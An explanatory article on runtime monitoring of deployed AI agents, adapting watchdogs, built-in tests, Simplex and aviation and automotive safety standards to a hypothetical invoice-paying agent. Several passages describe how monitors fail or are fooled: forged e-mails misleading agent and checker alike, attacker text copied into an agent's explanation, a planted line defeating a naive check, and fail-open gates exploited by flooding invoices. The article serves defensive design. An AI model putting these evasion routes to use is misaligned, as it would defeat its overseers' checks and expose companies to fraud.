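# Reserving compute for continuous self-checking in deployed AI agents

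## What watchdogs, built-in tests and runtime monitors do, and what an AI agent could check

A self-checking system tests itself while it works. Aircraft and cars have relied on self-checking for decades. They carry extra circuits, and their makers reserve processor time, solely to detect failures elsewhere on board. AI agents are much newer. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment system, and the people who run one need to find out during the run if it has gone wrong. Whether the older practice helps them depends on how independent a checker is of the thing it checks, which faults affect both at once, and how much computing the checking should get.

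Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay supplier invoices. When an invoice arrives by e-mail, the model reads it, looks up the purchase order, confirms from the warehouse record that the goods came, finds the supplier's bank account and calls the payment tool. The model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, passes it the e-mail, runs the tool calls it writes and keeps the logs. This agent may hang halfway through a batch, open the same purchase order forty times, pay €14,000 instead of €1,400, or send the right amount to an account that a fraudster put on the invoice. Only the hang looks like a crash, so the company needs another way to detect the other failures before the money leaves.

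### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a separate timer that resets or stops a system that fails to report to it on time. The simplest kind, the timeout watchdog, counts down from a set value, and the program has to reload it before it reaches zero. The program normally does this at regular points in its main loop. If the program hangs, the counter runs out and a signal resets the processor. Engineers typically choose an interval that covers the longest single task plus some margin, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*. With that margin, a task can run far too slowly or skip half its work and the program will still reload the counter in time.

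A windowed watchdog also rejects reloads that come too early. It has a lower limit, an upper limit and a later, final limit at which it resets the system. If a program is stuck in a short loop that reloads the timer thousands of times a second, a timeout watchdog will never detect the fault, but a windowed watchdog will detect it on the first pass through the loop because the reload comes before the lower limit. Some designs count early and late reloads as errors and reset the system only when these accumulate, so that one slow task does not cause a reset.

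The question-and-answer watchdog sends the processor a number, and the processor has to perform arithmetic or a bit operation on it and return the correct result within the time window. One common variant sends four such questions in sequence. Because the answers must come in a fixed order, a correct set is evidence that the right pieces of code ran in the right order.

A watchdog gives only weak evidence that a program is doing its work correctly. Tahoori (2019), in *Concurrent Error Detection*, a lecture at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, points out that a half-failed program may still reset its timer, and that the timer checks neither the data nor the results. Even a question-and-answer watchdog shows only that the processor can do a small calculation on schedule. A reset also doesn't remove the fault. On NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission, tasks of different priority blocked one another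 until the computer locked up. The watchdog restarted it, but data was lost, and the restarts recurred until engineers traced the bug and sent a software patch. In Tahoori's terms, a watchdog improves availability, because the system comes back sooner, but does not improve reliability.

Timing sets the standard that any such check has to meet. The detection delay is the time between a fault and the moment a check reports it. CentOS's *About external watchdogs*, documentation for a version of Linux for cars, gives the condition as a sum:

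detection delay + reaction time < time from the fault to a possible hazard

For the invoice agent, the time available to catch a wrong payment depends on when the bank releases it. If the bank releases payments in a batch at four o'clock, the company has until then. With an instant transfer, it has only seconds or no time at all.

A watchdog also has to keep working when the system it monitors fails. In Compliance Magazine recommends giving it a separate clock, a separate power supply and a place off the main chip, because a timer driven by the processor's own oscillator stops when the oscillator stops. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several components fail together. It can also happen in software. The Linux service manager can restart a hung program much as a watchdog would, but CentOS warns that a crash of the operating system's kernel stops the service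 manager too.

### Built-in tests

A built-in test is a test that equipment runs on itself at start-up, continuously in the background, or on request. The start-up test can be the most thorough because nothing depends on the equipment yet, so the test can disrupt it. Abaco, which makes military computer boards, says in *Five reasons you need Built-In Test (BIT)* that this test has the highest coverage of the hardware. A continuous test is limited to what it can read without disrupting the running work. IEEE's *Built-in Test* lists supply voltages, out-of-range sensor readings, communication error rates and the processor's status registers. Technicians start the on-request test after a fault report to find out which unit to replace.

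Real equipment mixes the types. Bombardier's Global 7500 business jet has an "initiated" test of its flaps and slats that maintenance crews can start by hand, but that also runs by itself every two days at power-up. If someone moves the flap lever during the test, the test stops and runs again at the next power-up, according to Bombardier's *SFECU Initiated Built in Test (IBIT) description*. The avionics industry's guidance, ARINC's *Guidance for Design and Use of Built-In Test Equipment (BITE)* (1988), gives the primary purpose of built-in tests as helping maintenance staff do their job cheaply. Much of the built-in testing on an aircraft exists to speed up repairs, and only part of it to stop a fault from doing harm in flight.

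A start-up test cannot catch a fault that comes and goes. If a stray particle flips a bit in memory at noon, the memory still passes its test the next morning, and only a check running at noon could have caught the error. *Concurrent Error Detection Using Watchdog Processors* (Majzik, 1996) cites estimates from the early 1980s that transient and intermittent faults occur 10 to 30 times as often as permanent ones and cause more than 90% of computer failures. Hardware has changed a great deal since then, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

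An invoice agent could have all of these. Before each batch, the harness might give the model a dozen old invoices with known correct answers and confirm that the payment tool and the supplier file respond. During the batch, it could count failed tool calls and slow replies. After a complaint, someone could replay the run. The closest equivalent to a question-and-answer watchdog would be a known invoice mixed in with the real ones. This would probably expose a fault that garbles every reply, but it would not help detect a forged invoice.

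### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor watches a running system's behaviour and raises an alarm or intervenes when the system breaks a rule. Unlike a watchdog, it needs somebody to write down what correct behaviour is. *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, by Kannan, Kim and colleagues, describes one of the first general designs, from the late 1990s. The designer states the rule in terms of high-level events, then defines how each event shows up in the program, for instance as a call to a particular function. While the program runs, an event recogniser turns raw observations into events, and a checker compares the stream of events with the rule. When the program breaks the rule, the monitor sounds an alarm or triggers a recovery routine.

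For the invoice agent, the rule might forbid any payment to an account unless the log already holds an approval for that payment to that account. The events are tool calls, which the harness already handles. *Soteria* (2026), a framework for checking agents' plans and actions, attaches simpler contracts to the tools themselves. A payment tool's contract may require a positive amount and a valid payment method before the tool runs, and a confirmation number afterwards. The monitor blocks any call that breaks the contract, but this contract would not stop a fraudulent payment, which can also meet all of these conditions.

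Whether the program waits for the monitor's verdict matters as much as the rule being checked. Kannan and colleagues let the program keep running while the monitor worked, so as not to disturb the program's timing. They also noticed that if the program stops sending observations, a monitor that gets the time only from those observations cannot detect a missed deadline. To detect it, the monitor needs a watchdog, which has its own clock.

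With payments, carrying on is usually the wrong choice. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) separates events that a monitor only observes from actions that the harness holds until the monitor has answered. A verdict that arrives after a payment can start a correction but cannot prevent the payment. Ferrando proves that holding actions at a gate keeps every completed action safe, provided that every action passes through the gate, and that the gate handles actions one at a time against an accurate record, rejects every unsafe one, and blocks actions if it fails. A real installation may not meet all of these conditions, and unsafe actions could then get through. Ferrando adds that a language model's statement that somebody approved a payment is not evidence of approval.

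A monitor is also limited by what the record contains. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules of the form "no risky action without prior approval" to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test suite in which planted instructions try to hijack agents doing office work. On the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks, which gives a miss rate (the share of real faults or bad actions that a check lets through) of 2.6%. But they also flagged 79.2% of the harmless banking runs. That makes the false alarm rate (the share of correct actions that a check flags or blocks) too high for practical use, even though the paper counted whole runs rather than single actions. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. Rules based on where the payee's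 details came from were better at telling attacks from harmless runs. However, when the researchers planted one line of text in the record, a naive version of this check missed 94 to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the lookup that produced them fixed this weakness.

### Four layers of an agent

The invoice agent has four layers, and each mechanism suits a different one. The chips do the arithmetic. The serving software loads the model onto the chips, queues requests and returns replies. The third layer is the agent's run, which may or may not be making progress. The fourth is the content of the action the agent proposes.

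| Layer | A fault in the invoice agent | Mechanism that fits | What can still slip past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A processor returns a wrong number and no error | Start-up and continuous built-in tests; a hardware watchdog for hangs | An error that the test patterns do not trigger |
| Serving software | The server loads the wrong version of the model | Questions with known answers; counts of errors and slow replies | A slight loss of quality |
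| Progress of the run | The agent hangs, or repeats itself | Heartbeats, step limits, loop detection | Steady progress towards a wrong payment |
| Content of the action | The payment goes to a fraudster's account | Runtime monitor; a second model | Whatever the rules and records leave out |

The lower two layers resemble what engineers already monitor in cars and aircraft, but the higher layers resemble it less. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) observes that classical failure detectors are designed for components that either work or crash, whereas an agent with a bad plan can return the same success code as one with a good plan.

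Watchdogs transfer most directly to checking an agent's progress, though they need adjusting. A timer suits programs whose running time is fairly predictable, but an agent may need two seconds for one step and ten minutes for the next. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a draft standard by Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), has each agent declare how often it will send a heartbeat, a short message that it is running. A separate server marks the agent as unreachable after two and a half intervals without a heartbeat. A side thread can keep sending heartbeats while the main loop is stuck, so the draft recommends sending them from the main loop and adding a counter that rises with each completed step. The server marks the agent as stalled if the counter stops rising for too long while work is pending, unless the agent is waiting for a human's approval.

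The agent that opens one purchase order forty times also raises its step counter forty times, so a rising counter doesn't reveal the loop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two remedies for such loops, a detector for repeated calls and a hard limit on the number of calls. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built a statistical monitor that learns what an agent's steps normally look like from healthy runs alone. It caught between 48% and 100% of loops, depending on the set of runs, but at most 20% of the cases in which the agent had received the wrong document. Dubey got better results on content by recomputing the agent's stated total from the tool results it had received. This check caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. Recomputing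 the total would catch the €14,000 payment if the agent had misread a correct record, but it would miss a forged invoice whose sums add up.

A small laboratory case shows how the simplest layer of protection gets left out. *Big Brains, Tiny Board*, *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) in full citation, would be a poor place to look for exotic failures: 

it describes an agent that looks after a camera trained on fruit-fly pupae, and what failed was an ordinary loop that saved the pictures. Somebody stopped a related service during other work, nothing restarted the loop, and 51 hours of data were gone before anyone noticed. The remedy included a heartbeat that does not depend on the language model. The board sends a scheduled message that the camera is working, and its absence alerts the researcher.

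### The ladder of checkers

The possible checkers differ in how much they share with the agent. The harness can ask the model, in the same context, whether the payment is right. This checker shares the most with the agent, including its weights (the numbers set by training), the forged e-mail and the reasoning that led to the payment. The same model in a fresh context sees the documents but not that reasoning. Both are self-checks, because the model that did the work also checks it. A model from the same family, perhaps a smaller one from the same developer, has different weights but much the same training. A model from another developer shares less, though the two models probably learned from many of the same web pages.

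Fixed rules share no training with the agent. Code that compares the account number on the invoice with the one in the supplier file cannot follow an instruction hidden in an e-mail. Separate hardware is the most independent option, because it has its own power, clock and login credentials and keeps running when the agent's machine does not.

The purpose of moving to a higher level of checking is to make the checker more independent of the agent. Two components are independent when the failure of one does not make failure of the other more likely. Suppose the agent gets one payment in 100 wrong and a checker misses one wrong payment in 20. If the two are independent, one payment in 2,000 is wrong and gets past the checker. If the checker misses exactly the payments that the agent gets wrong, the figure is still one in 100, and the company has paid for a checker that catches none of the agent's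 errors.

The rungs do not form a strict order, because they concern different kinds of sharing. A copy of the same model on a separate server keeps running through a power cut, but it repeats the model's mistake. A rule inside the agent's process resists persuasion, but it stops when the process stops. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model runs, is hard to place because it is a separate program but gets all its evidence from inside the agent. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes similar monitors for spacecraft, called "AI watchdogs". They use simulation data to link a neural controller's activations to its performance, and so warn when the controller leaves the conditions in which engineers validated it.

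The ladder also leaves out what evidence each monitor reads. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) imagines three strong models that all judge a payment from the same forged e-mail, and counts them as one monitor. Models that use less compute but read different records, such as the invoice, the company's supplier file and the supplier's own portal, would catch the fraud, since the forgery reaches only one of them. Accountants have long worked this way, matching the purchase order, goods receipt and invoice, and verifying changes of bank details through a separate channel.

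### Reserved capacity and spare time

Reserved compute is computing capacity set aside for checking, and the main task cannot use it even under load. A company could instead run its checks whenever its computers have time to spare.

Suppose the company's servers can handle 1,000 model calls an hour, and the agent needs ten calls to process an invoice and two more to check it. The overhead, meaning the extra computing that checks use as a percentage of what the main task uses, is 20%. On a normal day, 60 invoices arrive an hour, and processing and checking them takes 720 calls, which the servers can handle. At the end of the month, 100 invoices arrive an hour, and processing them takes all 1,000 calls, so the checks have to wait unless some calls are reserved for them. Reserving 167 calls an hour slows the agent to about 83 invoices an hour but leaves enough calls to check every invoice it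 processes.

If the check on a payment is late, an easily overlooked setting determines whether the payment goes through. In Ferrando's terms, a fail-open gate allows an action when no usable verdict arrives, and a fail-closed gate blocks it. With a fail-open gate, payments are least likely to be checked on the busiest days, and a fraudster who can send invoices can pick such a day or create one by sending a great many. A fail-closed gate keeps the money safe but stops the work. Neither outcome is attractive, so there is a practical case for reserving compute for the checks.

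The older mechanisms also differ in whether they reserve resources for checking or use spare time. A watchdog with its own clock and power supply has dedicated hardware, and safety-critical controllers may also have a second processor in lockstep or a paired channel. The flap test on the Global 7500 uses spare time and gives way to the pilot's lever. That is reasonable for detecting a worn brake, which will still be worn at the next power-up, but a wrong payment will already have been sent by the time a delayed check runs.

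A system also needs a fallback for when a check fails, which is a simpler, trusted behaviour or a safe state it can switch to. In the Simplex design, for instance, a verified controller can override a more capable, unverified one. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats applying such ideas to language models as an open problem, because an agent's failures come from lapses in probabilistic reasoning rather than from broken hardware or explicit logic errors. A fallback is easier to provide for the invoice agent than for most agents, because it can queue the payment for a clerk and an invoice can generally wait until morning.

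### The Partnership on AI report

On 11 September 2025, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. Its thirteen authors include staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub. They define real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls in a human. They argue that safety-critical industries show such detection can reduce harm, and that those industries offer a foundation for designing agents.

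According to the report, how much detection an agent needs depends on three factors: stakes, reversibility and affordances. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure would be, which is high for access to sensitive financial data and low for scheduling a meeting. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action, and the report lists financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages as irreversible. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing and chaining its own tools or remembering things between sessions. The invoice agent's stakes are high and its actions are hard to undo. The company can choose the agent's affordances, and a harness with four fixed tools and no lasting memory leaves fewer ways to fail than one with a terminal.

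Later evidence supports this attention to the set-up around the model. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws on 695 documented incidents and finds that the deployment configuration, not the model alone, determines what users can see, stop and undo when an agent fails. However, the three factors help a company decide only how much checking to do, not who should do it. A firm could rate its invoice agent as high-risk, spend accordingly, and still buy three judges that could all be misled by the same e-mail.

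According to the report, agents are already expensive to run, and monitoring can add comparable costs, which in the terms used here would mean an overhead near 100%. Poorly calibrated monitors may also overwhelm the people who read the alarms, or miss the failures that matter. Ten months later, its lead author co-wrote *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), which says that mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at this volume does not yet exist, and that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. It recommends tiers, with heavy monitoring for high-stakes deployments and lighter monitoring elsewhere. A single agent's actions can be tiered the same way. A repeat order for €40 from a supplier the company has used for ten years might need only the fixed rules, while a first payment to a new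 bank account gets every check the company can run.

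## What aviation and car standards require of a monitor

Aircraft and car makers have to explain why a single failure will not disable both a system and its monitor. Certified designs and published standards record their engineers' answers. These answers rest on careful judgement more than on measured results, since nobody has compared fleets with and without monitors. They are still detailed, and a company that runs an AI agent can copy some of the mechanisms directly.

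### Paired channels in airliners

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 as the first civil aircraft with a digital electrical flight control system. Each of its flight control computers has a control channel, which calculates how far to move a control surface, and a monitoring channel, which checks that calculation. According to *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), if the two results differ by more than a set threshold for longer than a set time, the system treats the computer as failed and isolates it, and a spare that is already running takes over. The threshold and time limit keep small, brief differences between healthy channels from causing false alarms.

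Two channels with the same bug would produce matching wrong answers. Airbus therefore used two types of computer with different processors, and separate software for the control and monitoring channels of each type, four programs in all. By the end of 1992, after 1.5 million flight hours, this precaution had mattered once, when the air conditioning failed on an aircraft and both computers of one type overheated and shut down. They contained a part that did not fully meet the temperature requirement. The other type took over. Extra computers from the same batch would probably have overheated too.

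The Boeing 777 has three identical primary flight computers, each with three computing lanes that use different processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD. The system takes the median of the three computers' outputs. If they command 2.0, 2.1 and 9.7 degrees, the surface moves 2.1 degrees despite the faulty third value. Separate teams wrote the software for the lanes, but Boeing had learned on an earlier project, the 7J7, that such separation is fragile. The 7J7 teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they permanently lost their independence. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between the 777's lanes comes from the processors and compilers rather than the software's design.

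DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, gives little credit for differences between versions of a program. An error in the shared requirements reaches every version, and designers usually cannot measure how dissimilar two versions are. Dissimilarity therefore counts only as extra protection. Airbus built each of its four programs to the strictest software level of the time, making no allowance for the other three.

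A company that buys a second developer's model to check its invoice agent is in a similar position. It can't measure well how different the models are, and it probably gives both the same written payment policy, so a mistake in the policy can cause both to make the same error. Comparing their outputs is also harder. Two good models will word an e-mail to a supplier differently, so the harness can only compare structured fields such as the amount and the account number. A median account number is meaningless, so the harness would need an exact match or a majority.

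### The search for shared causes

ARP4761, SAE International's guidance on safety assessment for civil aircraft, includes a procedure for finding such weaknesses, called common-mode analysis. Engineers first draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that would lead to an accident. Wherever two failures must happen together, they multiply the probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. The analyst checks each of these points against a list of possible shared causes, including requirements, parts, manufacturing, maintenance and environment. The designers then have to remove any shared cause or justify leaving it in. The current edition, ARP4761A, dates from December 2023. Ashmore and colleagues note that the 1996 edition helps engineers find these weaknesses but does not describe how to protect software against them.

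The invoice agent's tree has one important point of this kind, where a wrong payment goes out if the agent makes an error and the checker misses it. Possible shared causes include a forged e-mail that both read, an outdated supplier file, the payment policy, the cloud region where both run, and an update that changes both models on the same morning. Someone who knows the configuration could probably draw up this list in an afternoon, without a theory of language models.

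Ashmore and colleagues rate eight kinds of protection against different failures, and warn that their ratings are subjective. For software that produces no output, they expect significant benefit from failure detection and recovery, such as a hardware watchdog. When every copy of the software produces a wrong output and the error goes undetected, they expect only moderate benefit from diversity, and give their top rating only to extensive, imaginative testing. A convincing forged invoice causes this kind of failure, and testing helps only if somebody thought of a similar forgery beforehand.

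### Lockstep cores and the E-Gas concept

Many safety controllers in cars contain lockstep cores. Two identical processor cores run the same program, usually with one a couple of clock cycles behind the other, and a circuit continuously compares their outputs. Because of the delay, a voltage dip hits the cores at different points in the program and is less likely to cause the same error in both. Lockstep detects a flipped bit almost at once, but it misses bugs in the program because both cores produce the same wrong output. Similarly, two identical navigation units on the first Ariane 5 rocket both shut down because of the same software error.

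The nearest equivalent for an agent is to run the same model on the same input on two servers and compare the answers. A difference may indicate a faulty chip, but the comparison is noisier than in a car because language models often give slightly different answers on healthy hardware. Matching answers are no evidence that the payment is right.

Carmakers address software errors in electronic accelerators with the E-Gas monitoring concept. In these systems a computer reads the pedal and opens the throttle, and the main danger is unintended acceleration. According to the blog post *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), a working group of Audi, BMW, Porsche, VW and Daimler found that their monitoring systems were already almost the same and agreed to standardise them. If so, the design is good evidence of what engineers settle on when they face the same problem.

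E-Gas has three levels. Level 1 controls the engine. Level 2 normally runs on the same processor in protected memory, and uses a simpler calculation to find the most torque the pedal position could justify. If the engine's actual torque stays above that limit for too long, Level 2 reduces it. Level 3 uses a separate monitoring chip that sends the main processor questions, like the question-and-answer watchdog described earlier. The chip can independently switch off power to the throttle. The main processor also tests the chip, typically by deliberately giving a wrong answer to check that the chip detects it.

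| Level | Engine controller | Possible equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculates the torque and drives the throttle | The model reads the invoice and proposes a payment |
| 2 | Calculates the most torque that the pedal justifies and enforces that limit | Code calculates the most that the order and the goods receipt justify, and rejects anything above it |
| 3 | A separate chip tests the processor and can cut power to the throttle | A separate machine submits test payments that Level 2 should reject, and can withdraw the agent's bank login |

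E-Gas may be the easiest design in this section to copy. Level 2 only has to calculate an upper limit on torque, not the right torque, so it can be far simpler than the function it checks. Similarly, a few lines of code can establish that an invoice justifies a payment of at most €1,400 without interpreting the supplier's e-mail. This limit would stop the €14,000 payment but not a payment of the right amount to a fraudster, so the company needs a separate rule for account numbers.

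Engineers have since used the concept beyond engines. dSPACE offers a three-layer version for prototype cars in road tests. IAV's *Autonomous vehicles can rely on these chassis functions* describes another for chassis systems such as steering, in which a backup sensor must use a different technology from the main one so the same malfunction is less likely to affect both.

### ISO 26262 and its supplement for AI

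ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, distinguishes freedom from interference from independence. Freedom from interference means that a fault in one element cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement. For programs that share a processor, this means that one program must not corrupt another's memory, take its processor time or disrupt the messages it relies on. Independence is stronger because it also rules out failures of both elements from a shared cause. The standard calls both kinds of failure "dependent failures". A designer may divide a strict safety requirement between two elements that each meet a less strict one, but only after an analysis of dependent failures shows that the elements are independent.

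Running an agent and its checker in separate containers, with separate memory and reserved compute, prevents most interference between them, but not failures from a common cause, such as a forged e-mail that misleads both. The checker may not be free from interference either if it reads the agent's explanation, because the agent may have copied an attacker's instructions into it. A car's software can easily reject a message with the wrong format or a value outside its range, but such checks don't catch a persuasive paragraph.

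The standard also grades monitors by diagnostic coverage, the share of an element's dangerous failures that a check detects, weighted by how often each failure occurs. The grades are low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%), and the standard lists the grade a designer can typically claim for each mechanism. For example, the grade is low for a timeout watchdog with its own clock and medium for a windowed one, and it can be high for lockstep cores or a watchdog that checks both the timing and the order of the program's steps.

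These grades are a poor measure of an agent's monitor. A carmaker calculates coverage from a catalogue of hardware faults with estimated rates, but an attacker can choose attacks that the monitor misses. The grades also leave out false alarms. The approval rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested caught 97.4% of the banking attacks, which would count as medium, but false alarms made them impractical.

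The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains the reference in 2026. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it together with the 2011 edition of DO-178C, and reads both as barring a safety layer from using unverifiable output of a learned component. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 for AI in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues with a limited life before a full standard exists. A trained component can cause harm without any hardware fault or design error, because it handles some situations badly. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore covers these shortcomings as well as faults and errors, and extends the safety work to training data and to monitoring after release. Aviation is further behind. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE were still developing their joint process standard for AI in November 2026, according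 to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering.

### The Simplex design and ASTM F3269

Paired channels and lockstep need two components that can both do the job. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, needs only one capable component, and engineers don't have to verify it. It has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify;
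- a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified;
- a switch, also verified, that gives control to the simple controller when necessary.

The difficulty is in the timing of the switch. If it waits until the system is unsafe, the simple controller may be unable to help. Engineers therefore calculate a recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The switch lets the complex controller act only if the system will still be inside that region at the next check:

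next state(current state, proposed action) ∈ recoverable region

A car that approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the switch checks twice a second, the car covers 10 metres between checks, so the switch has to brake at any check that finds the wall less than 50 metres away. Checking ten times a second reduces this to 42 metres and leaves the complex controller more freedom. This approach assumes that engineers can write down the safe region, have a verified fallback, and know how quickly both the system and the monitor react.

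ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for using this design in aircraft, which it calls run-time assurance. The first edition, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems generally. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor compares the aircraft's state with its limits, and a switch selects either the complex function or a recovery function, such as one that climbs away from terrain. Developers must assure the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function to a level that suits the hazard, but the complex function can stay unassured.

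Several later designs relax one of Simplex's restrictions. Black-Box Simplex, cited in *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), works with controllers whose internals are unavailable. This matters for agents because most companies rent their models and cannot inspect them. According to Bansal and colleagues, the safe controller in Neural Simplex passes limited information back to the complex one to avoid unnecessary takeovers.

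### Conditions on the monitor itself

A monitor can also do damage, so adding one is worthwhile only under four conditions. It must not change what the system does unless the system breaks its specification. It must not make the system miss its deadlines. The system must be at least as reliable with the monitor as without it. Finally, adding the monitor must not force engineers to repeat most of the certification, so in practice they should leave the system's own code largely alone.

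The reliability condition allows a monitor to cause some failures as long as it prevents more. If the invoice agent would send ten wrong payments in a month, and a gate stops eight of them but corrupts three correct ones, the company sends five wrong payments instead of ten.

The other conditions are easier to violate than they look. A monitor that blocks many harmless runs fails the first condition. A checking model that competes with the agent for the same chips can violate the second, which is another reason to reserve compute for checking. A gate in front of the payment tool easily meets the certification condition because it leaves the model and its serving software unchanged. A probe meets it less easily, because somebody has to modify the serving software to read the activations and may have to retrain and revalidate the probe whenever the developer updates the model.

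### Whether an agent has a written safe region

Specifying a safe region takes a lot of work even for a simple machine. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2020) applied the first phase of ISO 26262 to the accelerator of an electric car and arrived at 7 safety goals and 202 safety requirements. An agent with a browser and a terminal can go wrong in far more ways than an accelerator, which has one pedal and one main way to fail.

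The work is more manageable when the tools are few. Misra and colleagues write a separate profile for each plant in their industrial test suite, listing its procedures, hazards and limits of authority. An action that fails any of five mandatory checks is ineligible, however well it scores elsewhere. The agent's authority may narrow during a run, for example when sensor data become unreliable, but a request from the model cannot widen it. The first release covers only a chemical reactor and a distillation column. Misra and colleagues state that the suite does not inherit the formal guarantees of a Simplex system, and that a pass applies only to one action under one version of one profile.

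Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can cover an agent's safe region. The harness can compare a plan with the user's instructions and the rules before anything happens. It can establish whether the surroundings are within the agent's approved operating conditions only after observing them, and whether a movement is safe only during the movement. In their example, a care robot's plan to visit three rooms passes the first check, but the second blocks one visit because a clinical procedure has started there. They propose three layers, each with its own probability of meeting its guarantee. If these are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then

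P(all three hold) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

If the probability for each layer is 99%, the system is safe at least 97% of the time. This bound is useful because it holds even if the layers' failures are related, but it requires knowing the three probabilities, and Bensalem and colleagues list estimating them from an agent's irregular records as an open problem. Their case for exactly three layers is also more convincing for a robot than for an invoice agent, which has no movements to control.

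Shielding, a relative of Simplex in which software corrects a learned controller's unsafe actions, is harder to apply to AI agents because it requires a model of how the environment responds to each action. Physics provides that model for a car, but no equation predicts how a supplier will respond to an e-mail. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which applies shielding to agents that change cloud infrastructure, accepts this limitation. Its gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic.

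A safe region can also be defined by immediate hazards alone, which misses threats to the overall task. Safety filters for cars normally check for collisions and road boundaries, and *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check that each command leaves the whole trip feasible. Similarly, an invoice agent could make forty correct payments and leave too little in the account for salaries. Ordinary code can guard against this by keeping a running total.

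For the invoice agent, then, the company can write down most of the region: amounts, known accounts, approvals and totals. It cannot write a rule that recognises a false document. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies here. Consider two situations that call for different decisions, such as a genuine and a forged change of bank details. Let α be the highest risk that the gate permits something unsafe, β the highest rate at which it fails to permit something it should, and δ how far the available evidence differs between the two situations, from 0 (identical) to 1 (impossible to confuse). Then

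α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the forged documents look exactly like genuine ones, δ is 0, and a gate that accepts at most 1% of forgeries must refuse at least 99% of genuine changes. Phoning the supplier can lower that 99% because it adds evidence, but a better model or more computing on the same documents can't. If the call raises δ to 0.9, the gate may need to refuse only 9% of genuine changes.

### Whether an agent has a verified fallback

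An agent's fallback is usually to do less. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that manages power systems for a fleet of vehicles. When a check fails or uncertainty is high, a supervisor limits the agent to monitoring, allows it only to reduce power, or hands the case to a human. Misra and colleagues count holding, verifying and escalating as valid actions, so an agent that is unsure of its diagnosis can still pass.

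*GURU* goes further and keeps a capable fallback. Learned agents propose, a rules engine decides, and a validated solver or collision-avoidance algorithm replaces the simple controller. This is close to the original Simplex design. It works because engineers had already written and validated algorithms for those tasks, but nobody has a verified algorithm that can answer an unusual complaint from a supplier.

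"Stop and ask" is therefore the fallback that most agents will get, and whether it is safe depends on the task. If a car's electronic throttle loses power, a spring returns it to just above idle, so the driver can crawl off the road. A car that steers itself cannot safely switch off its steering at speed. Elektrobit's *The Safe State* (2015) therefore compares designs that keep working after a fault, including designs with two control units. An invoice agent, like the throttle, can stop safely, because holding a payment for a day harms nobody. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database may leave half the records in each place. Its developers would have to make each step reversible before "stop" could count as a fallback.

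The fallback also needs enough capacity. If a clerk can review 30 payments a day and the gate sends 200, the clerk will start approving them without reading them.

### Whether an agent's reaction time is known

A car keeps moving while its monitor calculates, but an agent's harness can hold a tool call until the check finishes. For separate actions such as payments, the company can therefore choose the reaction time instead of having to predict it.

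The advantage disappears when conditions change during the check, such as when a share price moves or an approval expires. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) warns that queries to a language model may take too long for driving or medical robots. He suggests using smaller models or preparing predictions in advance, and argues that rule enforcement must remain formal. A language model may help to write rules or predict trouble, but if its suggestions prove unreliable, the monitor should discard them and fall back on ordinary checking. He adds that certification would have to change before evidence gathered during operation could properly count.

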